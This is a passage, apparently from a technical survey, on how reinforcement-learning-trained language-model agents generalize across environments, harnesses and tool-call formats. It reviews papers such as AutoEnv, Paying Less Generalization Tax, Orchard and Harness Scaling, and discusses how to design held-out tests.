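*AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes structural differences easier to control by dividing each generated environment into three layers. BaseEnv contains the state, actions, transitions, rewards and stopping rule. ObsEnv determines which parts of the state the agent can see. SkinEnv turns that information into the text or images that the agent receives. A developer can change one layer without changing the others. The retail and library desks, for instance, would share BaseEnv and ObsEnv but have different skins.

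The pipeline turns a theme into a detailed specification. Coding agents then write the three layers, along with a level generator and a validator that estimates the maximum reward, and repair errors. Of 100 themes, 65 produced environments that passed every check, at an average cost of $4.12 per environment. Zhang, Peng and colleagues selected 36 of these, with 358 levels, for the AutoEnv-36 dataset.

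Half of the 36 environments give a single reward for success, and half add up rewards over time. The agent sees all relevant information in 15 environments and only part of it in 21. Words have their usual meanings in 28 and are misleading in the other eight (poison might restore health). These three properties allow eight combinations, and the dataset includes all of them. The effective number of combinations is 6.6 because the environments are spread unevenly, with eight in some combinations and only one in others. This describes the environments' variety more clearly than the count of 36 does, although two environments with the same combination can still have very different rules.

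The pipeline runs a weaker and a stronger language model in each environment and discards the environment if the weaker one consistently scores higher. This check is a reasonable way to catch random rewards, but it may also remove some useful variety by discarding environments where a capable model's habits lower its score. Those environments would be valuable for studying proxy behavior.

Reading the code also doesn't guarantee an accurate description of the reward. In a trading environment, GPT-5 scored 139% of the estimated maximum. The validator had based that estimate on net profit and cautious assumptions about bonuses, but the environment rewarded every profit without subtracting later losses.

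The layers also help to separate the effect of wording from the effect of rules. Seven language models averaged 40.7% in the environments with misleading words and 34.9% in the others, so misleading words might seem to help. The researchers then took three environments with normal wording and reversed only what the agent saw. They report a 68.8% drop in performance, which suggests that the original eight environments simply had easier rules. In one of the reversed environments, Gemini-2.5-Flash worked out that the symbol for a wall marked open floor, but it still never reached the treasure. (That environment was a simplified version of the original, so the size of the drop is only approximate.)

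### One learning method across 36 environments

Zhang, Peng and colleagues also compared ways for an agent to learn from its own attempts. Most leave the model's weights unchanged. Instead, another model reads the attempts, identifies the environment's rules or the agent's mistakes, and rewrites the agent's prompt or code.

On a subset of six environments, the best single method raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 35.0% to 43.0%. Across all 36 environments, the best single method raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score only from 39.4% to 42.4%. Picking the best of four methods separately for each environment gave 47.8%, though this figure is somewhat too high because it takes the maximum of several noisy scores. The researchers conclude that fixed learning methods don't scale across varied environments.

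This result concerns learning methods and does not directly test training diversity. A direct test would train one agent on six environments and another on 36, then compare them on environments neither had seen. AutoEnv's experiments instead used separate training and test levels within each environment.

Adding environments doesn't fully explain the fall from eight points to three, because the model and the methods also changed. The method that gained eight points was not among the four that the researchers ran on all 36 environments, and the best of those four gained 5.8 points on the six environments. The paper also plots the average gain as the number of environments grows, but it adds them from the largest gain to the smallest, so the curve has to fall.

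Across the 36 environments, the best method's gain varied with the environment's structure. It gained 6.2 points where the agent could see everything relevant and only 0.7 where it couldn't. It gained 6.5 points where rewards added up over time and lost 0.5 where there was a single reward for success. The groups are small, but the differences suggest that an average gain depends heavily on the mix of structures in a test.

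### Training on one environment and testing on the others

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied which properties of a training environment affect performance in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, with GRPO on one environment at a time. The four environments were WebShop (find and buy a product that matches a request), Sokoban (push boxes onto targets in a grid), ALFWorld (simulated household chores) and SciWorld (simple science experiments, such as testing whether a substance conducts electricity).

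The untrained model solved 3.1% of SciWorld tasks, too few for reinforcement learning to work well. Liu and colleagues therefore started from both a "plain" model with no extra fine-tuning and a "warmed-up" model that had first learned to imitate recorded attempts at SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows success rates in percent, with scores on the training environment in parentheses.

| Starting model | Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
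|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | Nothing | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Plain | ALFWorld | (73.0) | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| Plain | WebShop | 10.8 | (58.0) | 12.8 | – |
| Plain | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | (48.5) | – |
| Warmed-up | Nothing | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Warmed-up | ALFWorld | (82.5) | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Warmed-up | WebShop | 17.0 | (67.0) | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Warmed-up | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | (49.8) | 13.0 |
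| Warmed-up | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | (38.2) |

Training greatly improved performance on the training environment, but 16 of the 18 scores on other environments fell. The plain model's WebShop score, for example, dropped from 34.4% to 15.2% after training on ALFWorld. Some of the smaller falls could be noise, but this 19-point drop is far too large. All eight starting scores are multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 attempts, which would give most of them a standard error of three or four points.

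The warmed-up model had already practiced three of the table's four environments by imitation, so only Sokoban was fully unseen. Its WebShop score fell by 4.3 points after Sokoban training, compared with 19.4 for the plain model. But training on ALFWorld or WebShop lowered its Sokoban score by four or five points, while the plain model's rose slightly. Liu and colleagues conclude that a warm-up protects performance on the environments it includes but makes performance on others more vulnerable.

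Narrow training can also raise scores on other tasks. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports that training on a simplified Sokoban improved performance on other games and planning tasks, though not on mathematics or database queries. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), training on command-line data alone raised scores in three other domains by 5.0 to 11.8 points. That model was learning to predict how an environment responds rather than to act in it, so its results don't contradict the falls in the table.

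### State richness and planning complexity

Liu and colleagues ranked the trained models on each unseen environment and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better. To explain why some training environments did less damage than others, they proposed two measures. State information richness is the average number of characters in a state. Planning complexity is the average number of steps in an attempt, with every failure counted as 50 steps. They calculated both from 128 attempts by the warmed-up model in each environment. The average change in the table below comes from the scores above.

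| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Sum of ranks | Average change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 | −6.7 |

The two best training environments have fairly rich states and long attempts. WebShop has rich states but shorter attempts, and ALFWorld has long attempts but short states. Neither state richness nor attempt length alone puts all four environments in the right order. Even a measure that did would be weak evidence, because a random ordering of four environments is right one time in 24. Liu and colleagues describe this evidence as indicative and not conclusive.

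Character count is a crude proxy for information. The full Sokoban state printed in the paper is about 3,000 characters long, close to the reported average, but only about 400 of those characters describe the current board. The rest are the rules, the previous observation and instructions for formatting the answer. If the measure counts all of this text, a developer could increase Sokoban's measured richness by writing longer instructions.

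The step count has a different problem, since it mostly measures failure. The warmed-up model failed about 86% of Sokoban tasks in the main evaluation. If it failed as often in the 128 attempts, failures alone would account for 43 of the 44 steps. The four environments also rank in the same order by steps and by the warmed-up model's failure rate. "Planning complexity" may therefore just reflect how hard the model found the environment, which could be due to confusing text or unfamiliar rules instead of long plans.

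Liu and colleagues ruled out the simple explanation that an agent loses more in other environments when it learns more in training. They doubled Sokoban training from 150 to 300 steps, which raised the warmed-up model's gain on Sokoban from 35.7 to 68.4 points, more than the gain from training on ALFWorld. Sokoban still ranked second of the four environments, although scores on ALFWorld and SciWorld each fell by about three points and the WebShop score rose by about three.

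They also found that realism and similarity of text were not the main factors. ALFWorld and SciWorld both describe rooms and everyday objects, while Sokoban is an abstract puzzle. Yet SciWorld's score fell to 10.0% after ALFWorld training and only to 13.0% after Sokoban training, so the most similar-looking environment doesn't always transfer best. The researchers judged realism and similarity informally, without computing a similarity score, so the experiment doesn't show how well an embedding measure would have predicted the results.

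### Adding irrelevant text

The stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to what the agent saw during training, without changing the goals, actions, transitions or rewards. In ALFWorld they mentioned extra objects, such as a dusty jug. In WebShop they added advertisements and unsuitable products, and in Sokoban they described rubble and sealed doors outside the reachable area. They added text to every training attempt for the plain model and to half of the attempts for the warmed-up model.

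The table shows average success rates in percent on the environments outside training. (For the plain model, these exclude SciWorld.)

| Starting model | Trained on | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with extra text |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Plain | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| Plain | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| Warmed-up | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
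| Warmed-up | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Warmed-up | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The extra text helped in all six cases. It raised 11 of the 15 individual scores, lowered three and left one unchanged. For the warmed-up model, Liu and colleagues report relative improvements of 7.0%, 33.4% and 5.7%, which match their printed scores. For the plain model they report 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5%, but applying their formula to the printed scores gives about 20%, 22% and 30%. Both sets of figures show improvement, but the smaller ones seem safer to use.

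Every average stayed below its level before training, so the extra text reduced the damage in new environments but didn't produce a gain. The plain model improved at least as much on its training environment with the extra text as without it, so the agents didn't avoid damage just by learning less.

This supports a causal role for richness, which the four-point correlation can't do. But the added sentences varied at random, so the agent not only had more text to read but also had to learn which parts of the state to ignore. That resembles shuffling the rows in the shop. A control with the same irrelevant paragraph in every state would help separate the effect of length from that of variation. If it worked equally well, length would probably be the cause, and if it didn't help, variation would be the better explanation.

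The choice of added text also affects the held-out test. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer could insert a page from WebShop into an ALFWorld room, as if a monitor were displaying it. This would be an easy way to add varied text, but WebShop would no longer be completely unseen. The appendix describes only synthetic additions for the reported experiments, which avoids this problem.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) sorts other disturbances besides irrelevant text by the part of the environment they affect: noisy text changes observations, distractor tools change the available actions, misleading tool descriptions bias the agent's choice of tool, and temporary errors change transitions. Comparing the effects of training with each one would show whether agents benefit from richer states in particular or from any unpredictability in training.

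Step-by-step reasoning also had a large effect. When Liu and colleagues turned it off, the warmed-up model's gain from Sokoban training rose from 35.7 to 60.7 points, but its scores on the other three environments all fell, including a drop from 20.0% to 9.2% on ALFWorld. A developer who tested only on Sokoban would have chosen the version that did worse on the other three.

### A larger replication

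Detecting a correlation across training environments takes many more than four environments. A true correlation of 0.6 takes about 20 to detect with 80% power at the 5% significance level, and a correlation of 0.5 takes about 30. With three runs per environment to average out chance, that means 60 to 90 training runs. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) adds useful cases by studying transfer across five environments, but five is also too few to detect such a correlation reliably.

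The choice of environments matters as much as the number. In a set of existing environments, rich states, hard tasks and unfamiliar topics may occur together. A better design, based on AutoEnv's layers, would use five sets of rules and make four versions of each, with short or rich observations and short or long solutions. This gives 20 environments in which richness and planning vary separately. Researchers could write the instructions once and exclude them from the character count, and measure solution length with a solver so that failures don't inflate it.

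A replication should also test each trained agent on several environments that were not used in any warm-up, and repeat the experiment with models of different sizes. Researchers could then compare how well structural measures, text similarity and gradient similarity predict the same scores. They could also check whether a property that helps an 8-billion-parameter model still matters for a much stronger one.

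## Checking what stays the same: harness, prompt and tool-call format

Structural measures compare environments but not the harness they run in. All eight environments in the example set run in the same harness, so an agent trained on them reads one style of system prompt, writes every tool call in JSON and receives every result in the same layout. A developer could double the number of rules, skills and topics in the set without changing any of that. If the held-out test also runs in this harness, a high score can't show whether the agent could do the tasks through a different interface.

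### How an agent comes to depend on its harness

When an attempt at the kettle refund succeeds, GRPO reinforces the brackets and field names along with the choice of order. Every successful attempt uses the same syntax, so the model never practices another. As with the order that always came first in the list, training rewards "call the tool in the format the instructions describe" and "call the tool in JSON" equally. Some learning of this kind is necessary, since an agent must write valid calls to use its tools. It becomes a problem when the instructions specify another format and the agent keeps using JSON.

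The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the KwaiKAT Team, describes three forms of this overfitting in coding agents. In format overfitting, more of the agent's tool calls fail to parse when the syntax changes. In context-structure overfitting, the agent depends on the order in which its training harness assembled the history. In control-flow overfitting, it depends on the harness to signal when to reflect and when to stop.

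The second and third forms are harder to notice because the agent's calls still work. If the shop's harness always keeps the full history in the prompt, the agent never has to write down an order number, so it may lose the number in a harness that keeps only the last three turns. If the training harness always includes an instruction to check the work before closing, an agent that checks carefully in training might skip the check in a harness without that instruction. Someone judging the agent's goals could mistake its response to the instruction for a general habit of being careful.

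### Listing the constants and changing them

A developer can look for these dependencies in four steps. The first is to list the parts of the harness and write down the value of each one for every training environment. For the example set, the list might look like this:

| Component | Value in all eight environments | A change to test |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Short list of instructions | The same instructions inside a long product description |
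| Tool names | Descriptive, such as `cancel_order` | Arbitrary, such as `tool_07`, with the same descriptions |
| Call syntax | JSON | XML-style tags |
| Observation layout | Bare record | The same record with a timestamp and process number |
| Context handling | Full history | Last three turns and a summary |
| Stopping cue | A closing message ends the episode | The agent must call a `finish` tool |

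The second step is to mark every component that has only one value across the training mix, which here means all six. Tool names differ between environments, but they are always descriptive, so the naming style counts as constant. Weighting the values by training attempts helps, because a component with two values is still nearly constant if one of them accounts for 99% of the attempts.

In the third step, the developer changes one component at a time and reruns the same tasks with the same model and verifier. The developer should log how many calls the harness could parse and how many tasks the agent solved. Suppose success falls from 70% to 35%, half of the attempts end in unreadable calls, and the agent still solves 70% of the rest. The agent can then still do the tasks but has trouble with the format, so more practice with formats would probably help more than new tasks.

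The fourth step is to change several components together, because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, an agent might cope with unfamiliar tool names by copying its own earlier calls, but fail when the harness also trims those calls from the history. Testing each change separately would not reveal this failure.

A new harness can also be better or worse in its own right. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, trained a personal-assistant agent that solved 59.6% of tasks at least once in three tries with a simple harness, and 73.9% with a stronger one called ZeroClaw. To separate the harness's own effect from the agent's dependence on its training harness, the developer can run the untrained model under both harnesses and compute

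$$\text{Excess drop} = (T_{\text{old}} - T_{\text{new}}) - (U_{\text{old}} - U_{\text{new}})$$

where $T$ is the trained model's score and $U$ is the untrained model's. If the new harness is simply harder, both models should do worse and the excess drop should be small.

### Swapping two coding harnesses

*Orchard* also includes a direct test with two software-repair harnesses. OpenHands is a full-featured framework, while mini-swe-agent has a minimal set of tools for running commands, editing files and submitting the result. Peng and colleagues collected 12,000 successful repair attempts under each harness, using the same teacher model (MiniMax-M2.5) and the same source of GitHub issues. They then trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on each collection, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of issues each model resolved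 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-checked GitHub issues.

| Training harness | Tested with mini-swe-agent | Tested with OpenHands |
|---|---:|---:|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| OpenHands | 28.0 | 53.5 |

The models averaged 55.7% in the harness they were trained in and 23.5% in the other. Differences in harness difficulty can't explain this 32-point gap, because each harness contributes one score to each average. The untrained model resolved 22.0% of tasks in OpenHands. After imitating 12,000 successful repairs in mini-swe-agent, it did slightly worse in OpenHands. Testing it only in mini-swe-agent would have shown a large improvement in software repair.

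The two harnesses differ in tools, observations and conventions, so the experiment doesn't identify which difference mattered. It may also overstate the problem for reinforcement learning, which reinforces any behavior that earns reward, because imitation trains the model to reproduce the teacher's exact tokens. But a developer who fine-tunes on one harness before reinforcement learning would start from a model like those in the experiment.

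Peng and colleagues also compared their full training recipe with two others. Their model had learned from attempts in both harnesses, by two teachers on two sources of tasks. It resolved 64.3% of the issues in mini-swe-agent and 45.0% of the same issues in Kimi-CLI, a harness that none of the three recipes had used. OpenSWE-32B resolved 54.9% in mini-swe-agent but only 3.6% in Kimi-CLI, and Scale-SWE wrote invalid calls in every harness except its own. The recipes differ in too many ways to attribute the better result to the second harness alone. The OpenSWE-32B scores do show the risk of testing only one new harness, since a test in mini-swe-agent alone would have missed the model's poor performance in Kimi-CLI.

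### Adding tool-call formats

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a cleaner experiment that varied the number of tool chat templates used in training but kept the amount of data and the training recipe the same. A template sets out how the prompt lists the tools, how the model writes a call and how the harness wraps the result. The formats included plain-language descriptions, JSON, Python-style calls, XML-style tags and TypeScript-style interfaces. Performance on SWE-bench Verified rose as the number of templates increased.

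This is good evidence that varied formats help, because nothing else in the training changed. The report concludes that varied formats improve generalization to new ones, but that conclusion needs a test in a format missing from all the training mixes. If adding templates also made it more likely that training included the test's format, some of the rise would come from direct practice with that format.

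The Qwen Team also tested whether ten models could follow the call formats of five coding scaffolds (another word for harnesses). GPT-5.2 ranged from 14.0% to 84.0%, MiniMax-M2.1 from 48.0% to 93.8%, and GLM-4.7 from 0% to 100%. GLM-4.7's average of 69.9% gives little idea of how it behaves in any particular harness, so it seems best to publish the lowest score along with the average. The team's own model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, averaged 92.7%, with no score below 83.0%. But the team had used in-house benchmarks to guide its data and improve the model, so this was probably not an independent test of it.

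Correct formatting doesn't guarantee equal performance in different harnesses either. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best average in the format test, at 93.7%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 67.2% to 72.6% across three harnesses. Qwen3-Coder-Next ranged only from 70.6% to 71.3%. Its training data included attempts from all three harnesses, so this result isn't strong evidence that its performance is independent of the harness, though it does show that one model can work about equally well in several familiar ones.

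KAT-Coder-V2.5 has the same problem. Its developers randomized tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompts, and ran reinforcement learning in mini-swe-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, OpenHands and other harnesses. They could do this because the verifier checks only the results of software tests, not the format of the calls. But the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* evaluates all its models on six benchmarks in Claude Code, one of the training harnesses. Using one harness makes the comparison between models more consistent, but the scores don't measure how well the agent would do in an unfamiliar harness.

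*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports results across several scaffolds and says that the substantive changes in its post-training were all in the data pipeline. Comparing the model with its predecessor doesn't isolate the effect of varied harnesses, because DeepSeek expanded the data, tasks and training attempts together and the model also has a new architecture. The results are consistent with the view that varied data makes an agent less dependent on its harness. An ablation that tests this directly would need to keep the model and the amount of data fixed and change only the number of harnesses.

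### A balanced set of 18 harnesses

The most detailed study of harness variety is Bai, Song and colleagues' *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They divided a harness into five components and had a language model, Opus-4.7, write two alternative versions of each.

| Component | Original | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | Set in a simulated product | Set in a story with a role |
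| Tool interface | Original names | Related names, plus tools that do nothing | Opaque names, plus tools that do nothing |
| Observation | Raw output | Added server details | Added XML-style details, such as duration |
| Context | Full history | Summary and last five turns | Last three turns, with a summary in a file |
| Workflow | Free | Plan first | Plan, then check progress every three steps |

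Choosing one value for each component gives $3^5 = 243$ harnesses. Training on all of them would leave little practice in each, so Bai and colleagues chose a balanced subset in which every pair of values from two different components appears equally often. A developer can then vary every component without always pairing, for example, opaque tool names with a trimmed history.

The number of harnesses needed follows from two conditions. Let $M$ be the number of components, $L$ the number of values for each, and $\lambda$ the number of times each pair appears. Any two components have $L^2$ pairs of values, so the number of harnesses is

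$$N = \lambda L^2 = 9\lambda$$

A second condition, called the Rao bound, sets a minimum:

$$N \geq 1 + M(L-1) = 11$$

The smallest multiple of nine that meets it is 18. In the resulting set of 18 harnesses, each value appears in six and each pair of values in two.

For every training task, the researchers picked one of the 18 harnesses at random and paired it with the most similar other harness, which in this set always differs in two components. The random choice spreads the tasks across the whole set. The agent attempted the task in one harness and then, at the next training step, in the other.

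The test used another 18 harnesses from the 243. None of these combinations had appeared in training, but every component value and every pair of values had. Comparing the two published lists shows that eight of the test harnesses differ from their closest training harness in one component, and the other ten differ in two. Because these held-out harnesses only recombine familiar parts, Bai and colleagues also tested the agents in Claude Code, a real product outside their design.

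They trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 13,500 office-style tasks involving files. They used both GRPO and PPO, a related algorithm that estimates progress with a second network instead of comparing a group of attempts. The table shows how many percentage points training in the 18 harnesses added compared with training in the original harness alone, averaged over three benchmarks.

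| Model and algorithm | New combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4B, GRPO | 9.80 | 8.66 |
| 4B, PPO | 3.57 | 2.47 |
| 30B, GRPO | 5.21 | 5.76 |
| 30B, PPO | 4.90 | 6.26 |

Training in more harnesses helped in every row. The average gain over single-harness training was only slightly larger on the researchers' own test, which used the new combinations (5.87 points), than in Claude Code (5.79).

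The results differ by benchmark, however. The 4B model with GRPO gained 15.5 points on ClawGym-Bench on the new combinations but 6.4 in Claude Code. It gained 3.3 and 9.0 points on JobBench-Easy, a set of harder professional tasks, and 10.6 and 10.5 on PinchBench. In all four rows, the new combinations gave the larger gain on ClawGym-Bench and the smaller one on JobBench-Easy. ClawGym-Bench comes from the same project as the training tasks. The test may therefore make a model look best when both the harness and the tasks are close to those used in training, though three benchmarks are too few to be confident about this.

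### How the baseline changes the answer

The original harness is the plainest of the 243 and was a poor one to train in. Bai and colleagues also trained the 4B model separately in three of the others. The table shows average scores over the three benchmarks.

| Training of the 4B model (GRPO) | New combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| Original harness only | 31.1 | 28.6 |
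| Best of the other three, alone | 35.8 | 36.1 |
| 18 harnesses | 40.9 | 37.2 |

Training in all 18 harnesses scored 5.1 points higher than training in the best single harness on the new combinations, but only 1.1 points higher in Claude Code. By this comparison, the researchers' own test on the new combinations overstated the advantage more than fourfold. The 1.1-point gap could also disappear in another training run, since the reported scores average three evaluations but don't capture variation between training runs. Using the best single harness as the baseline somewhat favors single-harness training, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which harness would do best. But the same harness was best on both tests, so a developer could have found it without using Claude Code.

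The best single harness had a product-style prompt, renamed tools, added server details, heavy trimming of the history, and planning with regular checks. All three alternative harnesses beat the original and include useless tools and irrelevant details in the observations. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that irrelevant text during training reduced the damage in other environments. The evidence is only suggestive, because each alternative also differs from the original in other components.

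Training in 18 harnesses raised the 4B model's score over the untrained model's by 21.5 points on new combinations of familiar parts and by 12.8 points in Claude Code. The test on new combinations therefore overstated the total benefit of training by about 70%, though it gave nearly the right difference between two ways of training. A developer choosing between training methods and a customer deciding whether to rely on the agent could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same test.

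The 30B model shows this more clearly on ClawGym-Bench. After GRPO in the original harness alone, it scored 59.8% in that harness, 48.1% on the new combinations and 46.0% in Claude Code. After training in 18 harnesses, it scored 59.6%, 58.6% and 49.6% respectively. With the broader training, its score was still ten points lower in Claude Code than in the original harness but only one point lower on the new combinations, so the new combinations alone would suggest that the agent had almost stopped depending on its harness.

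The untrained 30B model scored higher in Claude Code (37.6%) than on the new combinations (34.8%), so Claude Code isn't simply a harder harness for this model. Treating the new combinations as the old harness in the earlier formula gives an excess drop of $(58.6 - 49.6) - (34.8 - 37.6) = 11.8$ points. Some of what the agent learned was apparently specific to the components that Bai and colleagues designed.

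### Which harnesses, and how many

Several ablations with the 4B model test the parts of the method separately. The table gives percentage scores on two benchmarks after GRPO. In the "three harnesses" row, each value of each component appears exactly once.

| Training harnesses | ClawGym, new combinations | ClawGym, Claude Code | PinchBench, new combinations | PinchBench, Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
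| Original only | 37.3 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| Three harnesses | 48.8 | 43.8 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| 18 at random | 47.9 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| 18 balanced, one per task | 48.2 | 43.2 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| 18 balanced, same one twice per task | 49.8 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 48.6 |
| 18 balanced, random two per task | 50.5 | 43.2 | 53.2 | 50.2 |
| 18 balanced, four similar ones per task | 49.6 | 42.0 | 53.9 | 50.0 |
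| 18 balanced, two similar ones per task | 52.8 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 51.5 |

Three well-chosen harnesses gave about three quarters of the full method's improvement in Claude Code, and they matched or slightly beat 18 random ones in three of the four columns. Readers therefore learn very little from a report of "18 harnesses" that doesn't say how they differ. Covering every value once looks like a sensible starting point for a team with a small budget.

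The full method came first in every column, but some of its leads in Claude Code are only one or two points and could be noise. Perhaps the best-supported finding is that changing the harness when a task is repeated helps. Two similar harnesses beat two rounds in the same harness by 1.8 to 5.9 points, so extra practice on each task doesn't explain the gain.

More variety eventually lowered scores. Training in all 243 harnesses did worse than training in the balanced 18, even though the larger set included every harness in the researchers' own test. The run had 300 steps with 16 tasks each, for a total of 4,800 task slots. That gives about 267 slots per harness with 18 harnesses, but only about 20 with 243. Similarly, using four harnesses for each task would leave room for about 1,200 different tasks, compared with 2,400 for two. The results don't show that a large set of harnesses would be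 harmful with a larger training budget.

Bai and colleagues also compared training in their 18 artificial harnesses with training in OpenClaw, a complex harness that people use in practice. In Claude Code, the 4B model averaged 37.2% after training in the artificial harnesses, 35.1% after fine-tuning on attempts recorded in OpenClaw, and 33.4% after reinforcement learning in OpenClaw. Variety across harnesses apparently helped more than the realism of a single one, but it can't account for all of the difference, because training in the best single artificial harness gave 36.1%.

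### Failures that remain in the same harness

Agents can fail to generalize even when the interface stays the same. Peng and colleagues used the mini-swe-agent harness to test two models on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has repair tasks in several programming languages. Their own model fell from 64.3% on Verified to 51.0% on Multilingual, and OpenSWE-32B fell from 54.9% to 28.7%. The multilingual tasks may be somewhat harder for any agent, but Claude Opus 4.5 fell only from 77.8% to 71.8% in the Qwen Team's evaluations with the same harness. At least part of the larger drops probably comes from unfamiliar languages and projects.

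Reinforcement learning can also improve a model on one kind of task and not another while the harness stays fixed. Starting from a lightly fine-tuned model, it raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 2.0 points and the multilingual score by 6.7. Starting from a heavily fine-tuned model, it raised the Verified score by 3.2 points, but the multilingual score fell slightly. Peng and colleagues suggest that heavy fine-tuning had already specialized the model, so further training sharpened its behavior on familiar tasks and made it worse at others. Testing the model on familiar tasks in a new harness would not have revealed this uneven effect.

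Developers can separate the effect of a new harness from the effect of new tasks by testing both familiar and new tasks in the training harness and in a new one. *Orchard* comes close to this design. Its main model scored 64.3% on familiar kinds of task in a training harness, 45.0% after a change of harness, 51.0% after a change of tasks, and 20.1% when both changed. The 20.1% comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the 51.0% from a different benchmark, so the scores don't show whether one change hurts performance more when combined with the other. Running the same new tasks in both harnesses would show this.

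## Choosing how far the test environments stand from training

Developers can report a held-out score from testing an agent on familiar tasks in a new harness, different tasks in the same harness, harder tasks, new environments or another team's benchmark. Each of these scores supports a different claim.

### Seven kinds of held-out test

The table orders the tests roughly by distance from training. The examples assume that a developer trained an agent on the retail desk from the example set.

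| What is new | Example | What a pass supports | A shortcut that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | New customers and orders | The agent didn't just memorize answers | Cancelling the first order listed |
| Difficulty | Twenty orders per customer instead of four | The agent's method works on longer tasks | Believing every customer, if all of them tell the truth |
| Task types | Address changes, after training only on cancellations | The agent can use the same tools for a new purpose | Habits that suit this shop's rules |
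| Environments from the same suite | The library desk | The agent copes with new names and records, and perhaps new rules | The generator's row order |
| Environments from another pipeline | A shop built by a separate team | The agent doesn't need one generator's templates | Conventions that both teams follow |
| Harness | The retail desk with XML-style calls | The agent doesn't need one interface | Any shortcut in the tasks themselves |
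| Independent benchmark, fixed before training | A published customer-service benchmark | The developer didn't fit the test to the agent | Answers the base model saw in pretraining |

A test that is further from training doesn't always include the changes made in a nearer one. Running the retail desk in a new harness changes every tool call but doesn't rearrange the rows, so an agent that always cancels the first order could still pass. An independent benchmark can also be close to the training set if, for example, both draw repair tasks from the same GitHub projects. It is safest to list everything that changed.

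Tests on new instances are among the weakest tests of generalization. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers environments where a random seed determines each level. It concludes that if the developer trains on nearly all the seeds and tests on a few others, the test measures only whether the agent avoided memorizing the training levels. The survey still recommends this as a minimum standard, since the older practice was to test agents on exactly what they had trained on.

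Developers can learn more from a test if they control what varies. Suppose the training shops have either 2 to 10 orders per customer with a 30-day refund window, or five orders per customer with a window of 14 to 60 days. A test with eight orders and a 30-day window is interpolation, because training covered that case. Eight orders with a 50-day window is a new combination of familiar values, and 40 orders is extrapolation. The 18 test harnesses that Bai and colleagues designed were new combinations, while Claude Code was outside their design. A developer who only holds out random seeds can't tell how many test cases are of each kind, because a seed doesn't show the values of these factors. The easiest factors to vary may not be the most useful. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state but only 19 vary the rules.

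A score pooled across test sets hides how well an agent does on each one. Suppose a developer tests two agents on 1,800 new instances of the training environments and on 200 problems from another team's environments. Agent A solves 90% of the new instances and 30% of the other team's problems, while agent B solves 80% and 60%. Their pooled scores are 84% and 78%, so agent A looks better, but a customer whose software is unlike the training environments should probably choose agent B. The pooled score weights each kind of problem by how many the developer happened to have, and new instances usually count the most because they are the easiest to make.

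### Training on one environment and testing on five

Xi, Guo and colleagues tested two of these kinds of separation in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and averaged the score on each test task over eight attempts. The five environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search tool), TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world).

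The researchers first varied only the difficulty, splitting each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. Training on easy WebShop tasks raised the 7B model's score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.4% it reached by training on hard tasks. On SearchQA, training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4% to only 21.1%, compared with 27.0% after training on hard questions. The paper recommends training on easy tasks and then hard ones, and describes this order as best in most cases. It has the highest overall score in five of the ten printed comparisons.

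They then trained each model on one environment at a time and tested it on all five. The transfer matrix below shows the change from the untrained model in percentage points, with the 3B result first and the 7B result second. Changes on the training environment are in parentheses.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebShop | (+72.6 / +57.9) | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 |
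| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | (+18.1 / +14.9) | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 |
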